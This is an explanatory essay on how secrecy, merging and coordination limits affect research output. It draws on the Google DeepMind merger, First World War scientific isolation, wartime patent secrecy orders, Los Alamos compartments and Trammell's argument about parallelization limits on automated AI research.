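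Google's results don't establish whether the merger worked. They might have suggested success in 2025 and failure in 2026. Over those three years, Google also bought far more chips, brought back Noam Shazeer and then lost him, and could learn from whatever its competitors published. Nobody knows how two separate laboratories would have done. If the merger did produce Google's lead in late 2025, it took about two and a half years, so a company can't expect quick results from joining two large groups.

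Merging may also leave fewer people working on unusual ideas. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors over the preceding year. According to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*, the newspaper described this as an overhaul of the strategy that had made DeepMind a leading laboratory. A single strategy avoids duplicated work, but if the strategy is wrong, no second group is trying something else. However, the reassignments came three years after the merger, and Google might have made them even without it.

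### Scientists cut off by the First World War

Evidence from other sciences gives a better idea of what happens when communication stops. The First World War split most of the scientific world into the Allied countries and the Central Powers. Foreign journals arrived late, organisers cancelled international conferences, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) examines how this affected 8,734 university scientists, using data from 1905 to 1930.

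The share of scientists' citations that went to recent research from the opposing side fell by about 85 percent, relative to research from their own country. They probably didn't know about the newer work. If they had been refusing to cite their enemies, they would likely have stopped citing enemy research from before the war too, and they didn't.

Iaria and colleagues then compared fields that had depended on the other side's best research with fields that had relied on their own. Before the war, 32 percent of American biochemists' citations to leading research were to work from the opposing side, mainly Germany, compared with 6 percent for American biologists. After 1914, the number of papers the biochemists published each year fell 33 percent relative to the biologists. The output of Italian physicists, who had been among the most dependent on the other side's research, fell by an estimated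 55 percent relative to scientists who had cited leading research only from home.

Major advances declined the most. Before the war, a scientist in a dependent field had about a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of publishing work that led to a Nobel Prize nomination. The estimated fall was just as large, so the chance practically disappeared. Losing access to the most-cited 1 percent of papers reduced output about twice as much as losing access to the top 3 or 5 percent. In absolute terms, the more productive half of scientists also lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the less productive half. Talented researchers evidently couldn't make up for the missing knowledge, and may have been best able to use it.

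Iaria and colleagues checked for several other ways the war could have disrupted the dependent fields. The results held when they left out chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons, and when they allowed for deaths and for fighting on a country's territory. American scientists showed a similar pattern, although no battles took place in the United States. One weakness is that scientists who had relied on foreign research from their own side also seem to have published less, though their output fell by about half as much. That smaller fall could be due to chance, but so could the difference between the two falls in the main comparison.

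For AI companies, the result about the top 1 percent matters most, because the papers DeepMind delays are the strategic ones. But the scientists lost contact for years, while AI methods often spread within months. AI researchers can also download open models and hire people from rivals, and an American biochemist in 1916 had no equivalent of either. The losses from secrecy in AI should therefore be considerably smaller than 33 percent, though nobody has measured them.

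### Patents under secrecy orders

During the Second World War, the US patent office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, covering roughly one in 25 applications, for inventions ranging from radar to synthetic rubber. Applicants received no patent while the order lasted and could go to prison for disclosing the invention. The office lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945, so an invention from 1940 could have stayed secret for five years and one from mid-1945 for only a few months.

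Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this difference to measure the effect of longer secrecy. He compared citations to secret and ordinary patents of the same type and year, and looked at how the gap changed over the war. He couldn't use the gap alone, because officials had picked the more important inventions to keep secret, and those attracted more citations anyway.

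Among companies that did not work for the government's wartime research agency, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. By another estimate, they received 1.65 times as many citations. The difference came from citations by other companies. Companies cited their own secret patents as often as before, as one would expect if outsiders cited the patents less because they didn't know about them.

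Most of the loss was temporary. Patents with shorter periods of secrecy received more citations from inventions filed three or four years later, but the difference then faded. Gross interprets this as a lost generation of follow-on inventions, rather than as permanent neglect of the secret ones. Secrecy also seems to have delayed products. He searched the chemical company Du Pont's catalogues for new chemical terms from wartime patents. The 1944 and 1946 editions contained almost none of the terms from secret patents, compared with about 10 percent of the other terms. The other editions showed no significant difference.

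Besides hiding information, a secrecy order took away a company's patent rights and often its chance to sell the invention. The companies with the most secret patents moved away from the affected technologies until at least 1960. AI companies choose what to keep secret and still sell their models, so they have no such reason to abandon a field. The effect on other companies' follow-on work is therefore more relevant to AI research.

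The wartime research agency's own contractors showed no detectable loss of citations. They could, for example, ask permission to share a secret invention with military suppliers. They may have differed from other companies in other ways, but this suggests that limited sharing with the right people can avoid much of the damage from secrecy.

### Compartments at Los Alamos

The leaders of the Manhattan Project disagreed about how widely to share information within the project. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each worker to know everything the job required and nothing more. He thought this protected secrets and kept people focused on their own work. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, believed that scientists could not solve the bomb's problems without discussing them. As a compromise, Los Alamos held a regular colloquium where its scientific staff could hear about the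 laboratory's work as a whole, but information sharing between Los Alamos and the other sites remained strictly limited.

The physicist Richard Feynman later told a story that supports Oppenheimer. Young technicians at Los Alamos were running calculations on IBM machines without knowing what they were for, and completed three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them about the bomb, they finished nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate, and invented better procedures on their own. But by then the technicians had months of practice, and Feynman had just taken over as their leader, so learning the purpose of their work can't account for the whole speedup.

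Feynman also described a danger at Oak Ridge, where workers handled uranium without knowing that water could make a chain reaction more likely. A visiting scientist from Los Alamos noticed that they were storing it unsafely. The workers could not have asked for the information they lacked, because they didn't know it existed. Need-to-know rules generally have this weakness, because somebody has to decide in advance what each person will need to know.

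Groves' strongest evidence came after the war. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given the Soviet Union detailed information about the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed its design. Tighter compartments might have limited what Fuchs learned, but he worked on the plutonium bomb's design, so even Groves' rule would have let him know much of what he passed on.

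No second project worked on the same bomb under different rules, so we can't know how much compartmentalization slowed or sped up the Manhattan Project. AI companies face a similar tradeoff. If researchers can't see other teams' results, a spy or departing employee can take less information, but researchers also repeat more experiments and miss more errors.

### A ceiling on useful research effort

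All of these cases involve people, whose numbers grow fairly slowly. AI could soon add research labour much faster than companies learn to organise it. The economist Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that standard models of research omit this problem.

Those models do allow for some duplication. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, uses this formula:

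rate of progress = constant × (number of researchers)^λ × (level of technology)^(−β)

If λ is 3/4, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, whether the number rises from 1,000 to 2,000 or from one billion to two billion. Multiplying the number of researchers by a billion would make progress more than five million times as fast, until the rising level of technology made further advances harder.

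Trammell finds this implausible. However many of today's engineers joined a robot factory, they could not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds. He proposes a limit:

useful research effort = the smaller of research inputs and the amount that people can currently divide and combine

He calls the means of dividing and combining work "parallelization technology". One example is Anthropic's system for running agents as a team. Suppose a company's tools and organisation can handle the work of 2,000 researchers at once. Growing from 1,000 to 2,000 doubles its useful effort, but adding another 1,000 achieves nothing until the company finds a better way to divide the work. Research inputs include chips as well as people, so buying more chips would not raise this ceiling, whereas it would relieve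 a compute shortage.

Part of the limit comes from experiments that must follow one another. If a project needs three rounds of three-week training runs, and each round depends on the last, it takes at least nine weeks. More chips of the same kind would let the company run other projects at the same time, but only faster chips or a better method would shorten the nine weeks. Levin and Maas similarly argued in 2020 that investment speeds up a programme most when separate units can work on different problems at once and test their answers quickly.

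The rest comes from coordination. Researchers have to avoid duplicating work, learn from each other's results and fit the pieces together. Much of this should be easier for AI agents than for people, since a new agent can start with all of another's knowledge. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from switching to them. But agents that start from the same model make similar mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Such agents would be like laboratories in the earlier example that all choose from the same 20 experiments, so adding more would produce mostly repeats.

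What happens after AI automates research then depends on how quickly the means of dividing work improve:

| How fast they improve | Result |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs grow | The standard models' predictions still hold |
| More slowly than inputs, but faster than technology in general | Progress still accelerates explosively, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Progress may become faster, but does not keep accelerating |

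Other researchers expect bottlenecks to matter less. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI fully automates software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors, and growth becomes explosive within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough. But Trammell says that no economic model or AI forecast had included parallelization technology when he wrote, so a simulation without it can't establish whether bottlenecks would prevent explosive growth. A commentary on his work, *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological*, suggests that agents may eventually share their internal states directly. That would remove most of the coordination problem, and the main limit would then be the time that successive experiments take.

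Trammell thinks a lack of research inputs has usually held back technology more than a lack of ways to organise them has. If he is right, poor coordination is unlikely to be the main reason for slow progress over a decade. But this is his judgement rather than a measurement, and it covers technology in general. A company that doubles its staff every year could still, for a while, hire people faster than it can organise them.

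He proposes an experiment to find the ceiling. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently, and the same amount of time to work on it. If 10 agents made far more progress than one, but 100 made hardly more than 10, the ceiling would lie between 10 and 100. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far such tools can raise it. The time needs to be fixed because research on any problem gets harder as the easy improvements run out, and the resulting slowdown could otherwise look like a failure of coordination.

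The result would probably be too optimistic for frontier research. A NanoGPT run is short and cheap, and researchers can tell from a single number whether a change has helped. At a frontier company, experiments can take weeks and researchers often disagree about what the results mean, so the ceiling could be much lower.

The second proposal that the commentary quotes from the paper behind Trammell's essay needs no new experiments with agents. Researchers could check whether each of the many improvements made to NanoGPT's training over the years works without the others. Separate teams could have found independent improvements at the same time, but adding people would not have brought an improvement much sooner if it works only once an earlier one is in place.

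Teams can also duplicate some of one another's work even when they make different discoveries. When Gundlach and colleagues tested changes on small Transformers, the combined gain was much smaller than the separate gains implied, so many of the changes must have partly addressed the same problems.
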